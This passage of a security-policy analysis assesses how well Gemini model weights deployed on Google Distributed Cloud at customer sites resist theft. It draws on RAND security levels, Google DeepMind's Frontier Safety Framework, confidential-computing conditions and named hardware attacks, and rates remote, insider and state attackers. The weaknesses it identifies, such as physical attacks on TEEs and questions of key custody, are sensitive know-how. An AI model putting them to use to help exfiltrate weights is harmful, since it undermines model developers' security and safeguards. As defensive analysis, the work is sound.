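Both analysts made predictions that affect the risk of weight theft, though neither discussed it. Dekate did not expect most companies to run generative AI on their own premises in the long term. If he is right, GDC will have fewer sites where thieves could try to steal the weights. If Dickerson is right about data, customers should be content with a smaller or older model, and Google could keep its strongest models off GDC at little commercial cost.

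TechTarget also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI did not let customers run their latest models on-premises at the time. It gave no reasons, so this is not evidence that either company considered the risk too high. Two months later, Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote that one use of confidential computing is to install a model at a customer's site without sharing it with the customer.

The harshest critics, security specialists such as Moore and Schneier, objected that confidential computing does not protect against people with physical access. They were criticizing the technology in general, not Google's product. Their objection applies more to GDC connected than to GDC air-gapped, because Google's own staff probably operate the air-gapped machines.

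### RAND's levels and Google's recommendations

RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a developer should be able to stop. Google DeepMind uses the same scale in its rules for dangerous models, the *Frontier Safety Framework*. The current version appears to be 3.1 (2026), the newest listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in July 2026.

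The framework defines several critical capability levels at which a model could raise the risk of severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. Google recommends a minimum security level for each and has added a security level of its own, Security Level 2+.

| Level | Attackers a developer should be able to stop | Google recommends it for a model that |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | – |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | – |
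| SL2+ (Google's addition) | Also insiders and well-resourced groups that are not states | Gives serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation |
| SL3 | Criminal organizations and insiders | Has substantially accelerated AI development |
| SL4 | State-sponsored groups and similarly capable institutions | Can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at similar cost |
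| SL5 | The most capable states | – |

Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goal for each level but not RAND's lists of concrete measures, so Google decides which measures are enough. It also believes the recommendations will work only if the whole industry follows them.

Google accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that is very good at hacking. It still recommends only SL2+ for such a model, arguing that defenders can use AI too and that stronger security would slow innovation. This reasoning is especially relevant to GDC because a state that would have to break into Google's own data centers could instead be a GDC customer.

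### What the framework requires at a customer's site

Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels for Google's most capable models to version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, two months before Google announced Gemini on GDC. But the security provisions in version 3.1 do not mention weights at customers' sites, and Google has not published which level Gemini on GDC meets.

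A model that has reached none of the framework's thresholds counts as an acceptable risk, and the framework sets no minimum security level for its weights, so the offer may not have to meet one.

The strongest relevant evidence concerns Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) described as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside summary, the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. The alert threshold is an early warning that requires Google to examine how close the model is to the critical level and to prepare a response.

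Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which Google listed for GDC in 2025, are older than Gemini 3.1 Pro and probably less capable, so they are unlikely to have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Comparison with 3.1 Pro is less useful for Gemini 3.5 Flash, now available on GDC air-gapped, because it is from a later generation. A buyer can ask Google for its assessment of that model.

Google's newest models are its most capable, so they are the most likely to need stronger protection. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although the model was automating some parts of the work. That suggests Argon had not reached the level for which Google recommends SL3. Google released a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Its October release for GDC air-gapped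 used neither model.

If Google did install a model that had reached a critical level, it would struggle to apply SL2+ at a customer's site. Google DeepMind gives examples of what the level may involve:

- teams that look for insider threats
- background checks on people with sensitive access
- security tests that imitate well-resourced attackers
- staff who can respond to incidents at any hour

Google can do all this in its own buildings, but on GDC connected, the customer's staff and Dell's technicians also have access to the hardware. Google does not employ them and probably cannot vet them. At an air-gapped site, a government customer may have vetted the operators and guards itself.

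The framework also lets Google decide that security below the recommended level is adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models no better. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new SL2+ standard but criticized the framework for relying on Google's internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Google could therefore approve the security of a customer's GDC site without anyone else checking the decision.

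Under the framework, Google has to guard against theft and also prevent people from misusing a dangerous model through its normal interface. The suggested methods for preventing misuse include monitoring, suspending accounts and fixing newly discovered ways around the model's safeguards. At an air-gapped site, Google cannot monitor use remotely, and somebody has to carry each fix in. The framework allows Google to count a small, private deployment as less risky than a public one, which may compensate for these limits. However, someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards altogether, and Google DeepMind gives this as its main reason for protecting the weights of such models.

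### Conditions for the highest levels

RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need SL4 or SL5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize the conditions that the trusted execution environment (TEE) must meet. The table compares Gemini on GDC with those conditions, based on Google's documentation and the inferences in earlier sections.

| Condition | GDC connected | GDC air-gapped |
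|---|---|---|
| The TEE protects against physical attacks | No. Intel excludes most of them, and researchers have carried them out | No, if it relies on Intel TDX |
| The TEE generates the key to the weights and stores it | Probably not. Google's own servers probably hold the key | Not documented |
| Google specifies, audits and signs the code in the TEE | Partly documented. Attestation requires an approved program, but Google has published no audit | Not documented |

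Only new processors can satisfy the first of RAND's conditions for SL4 at a site whose owner might steal the weights, so no product that relies on today's processors can meet those conditions. Google does not need SL4 for a Flash model, but would need it for the most dangerous models in its own framework.

Meeting the second condition without the first could even do harm. If a TEE in the customer's building stores the key, the customer could take it with an attack like TEE.fail. Google probably keeps the key on its own servers until a machine passes attestation. On today's hardware, that may be safer than following RAND's condition exactly.

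Pattern Labs and Anthropic are also strict about who holds the key. If anyone other than the model owner controls the key server, and only software rules protect the key, that party can technically decrypt the weights. Google probably passes this test on GDC connected, because it owns the model and runs the key server. NVIDIA's general design puts the key store at the customer's site, so it would fail unless hardware also protects the key store from the customer. The same test applies to an air-gapped site, where the key is probably in the building.

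For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key server disconnected and connecting it only when a model needs to start. This would be difficult for GDC connected, since customers' machines may restart at any hour. It would be easier at an air-gapped site with Google's operators on duty, who could connect the key server for a restart and then lock it away again.

The paper also recommends that every party be able to inspect the source code of the program inside the TEE and confirm that the running program was built from that code, which would help the customer. One method is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. Google's documentation for GDC connected does not describe a way for customers to make these checks.

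The paper treats each GPU as a separate device and excludes the connections between GPUs, so it can't be used to assess NVLink.

### Protection against five kinds of attacker

A single security level hides large differences between attackers. A remote hacker and a ministry that owns the building might want the same weights but face very different obstacles. The verdicts below are inferences from the documented design and the published attacks. Nobody has published a test of the product.

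| Attacker | GDC connected | GDC air-gapped |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | **Good.** The intruder must take over the host and then break into the CVM, or compromise key release at Google. | **Very good.** There is no connection to attack. The intruder needs someone to carry harmful software in and the weights out. |
| Curious administrator | **Good.** Google manages the host, and the CVM's memory is unreadable with ordinary tools. | **Fairly good.** The customer's staff probably don't administer the host. Google's operators do, and could read the weights if Gemini does not run in a CVM. |
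| Dishonest repair worker | **Fairly good.** The worker can attach a device, but also needs control of the host software. | **Fairly good.** Escorts and clearances add obstacles, but Google has not documented what happens to failed disks. |
| Company owning the machine | **Poor, if the company is determined.** It controls the server before Google's technician arrives and can hire specialists. | **Uncertain.** Google's operators are in the way, but the company controls the building and Google cannot watch remotely. |
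| State owning the site | **Poor.** It has specialists, money and the means to keep a theft secret. | **Poor.** It may also have vetted the operators, and it can order the guards to let its technicians in. |

The verdicts on remote intruders are the most reliable, because confidential computing is designed to stop attackers who have only software access. The main dangers on GDC connected are a flaw in the program inside the CVM and a breach at Google. A breach of key release could expose more than one customer's machine.

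The verdict on the repair worker assumes that the worker acts alone, without an administrator who can help to take over the host.

If Google confirmed that it resets the processors' keys at installation, checks the host through a second chip and ties the GPUs to the server, the weights would look better protected against a company that owns its machine. To reach them, the company would then have to take control of the host while Google was managing it, which is much harder to do unnoticed.

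Similarly, written confirmation that Gemini always runs in a CVM on GDC air-gapped would raise the verdict on protection against a curious administrator there to "good". The verdict on protection against a state would improve only with processors that resist physical attacks, or a building that the state does not control.

GDC connected could plausibly reach SL2+ against outsiders. But SL2+ covers attacks by well-resourced non-state groups, including a customer that develops competing models. Google has not documented enough to show that the product would stop such a customer.

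### The case for the offer

Despite these weaknesses, Google has good reasons to offer Gemini on GDC. One is that it limits which models it offers there, so a thief would get a Flash model, or perhaps Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google replaces its models so often that the stolen copy would soon be outdated. The loss would still matter, because the weights could show a competitor how Google builds its models.

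Google also seems to think even its lightest models are worth protecting. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a cryptographically sealed system meant to keep the test questions secret and protect the model's weights.

Google can also choose its customers, and most of those it has named are government agencies and large companies. A bank caught copying Gemini would face a lawsuit, a scandal and the loss of a supplier, in exchange for a model it can already use. This argument is weaker for governments, which have less to fear from a lawsuit and may want the weights for other reasons, such as removing the safeguards or keeping the model if Google withdraws it.

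Many of these customers could instead use an open model, whose weights anyone can download. They could inspect the model, retrain it and keep it indefinitely, and no supplier could switch it off. Dekate pointed out that they would give up the supplier's liability and support. If Google refused to put Gemini on customers' sites, it would avoid the risk of theft there, but those customers would probably use open models instead of sending their data to Google's cloud.

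Open models also limit the harm that a theft could do to the public, because a stolen Flash model gives criminals little new if anyone can already download a model of similar ability. Google DeepMind accepts this reasoning and may lower its security recommendations when similar models are available with weaker protection. The reasoning doesn't cover commercial harm to Google, and it doesn't apply to any model that is clearly ahead of the open ones.

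The offer seems reasonable for the models Google has put on GDC so far. It would be much harder to defend for a model that could automate AI research, because a single determined state customer could then obtain weights that Google's own framework treats as potentially catastrophic in the wrong hands.

### Comparison with SpaceXAI and Cohere

SpaceXAI is in a similar position to Google. NVIDIA's promise for SpaceXAI's models on customers' premises explicitly covers the weights, so SpaceXAI has a clearer claim on its supplier than Google has. But a Dell server with a current Intel or AMD processor has the same physical weakness whichever model it runs.

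Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, uses similar hardware for a different purpose. Its Model Vault Encrypted service keeps customers' prompts and answers secret from Cohere itself and from the cloud provider that hosts the service. In Cohere's *Security Model*, the company lists the risks that remain:

- side channels, such as clues from timing or the processor's cache
- attacks that require deep physical access, such as probing a chip or measuring its power use
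- observation of metadata, including the size and timing of requests and which model the customer is using
- interruption of the service by whoever operates the infrastructure

The examples of physical attacks on this list are laboratory techniques, while TEE.fail and DDRop need only inexpensive equipment placed between the processor and its memory. Cohere's customers have less reason than Google to worry about physical attacks, because the machines are in a cloud provider's buildings and the provider would have to attack its own customers.

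Cohere's design lets customers check more of how their data is handled. Cohere says that the software inside its protected machines is open source and that outsiders can audit the process that builds it, although some firmware from the hardware and cloud suppliers remains closed. The customer's computer checks the attestation result before it sends any data. These measures are not meant to protect Cohere's weights from a customer.

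Google could publish a similar list for Gemini on GDC, with separate entries for the customer's data and the weights. A buyer can ask for one before signing. The most useful entry would be Google's position on physical attacks by the machine's owner.
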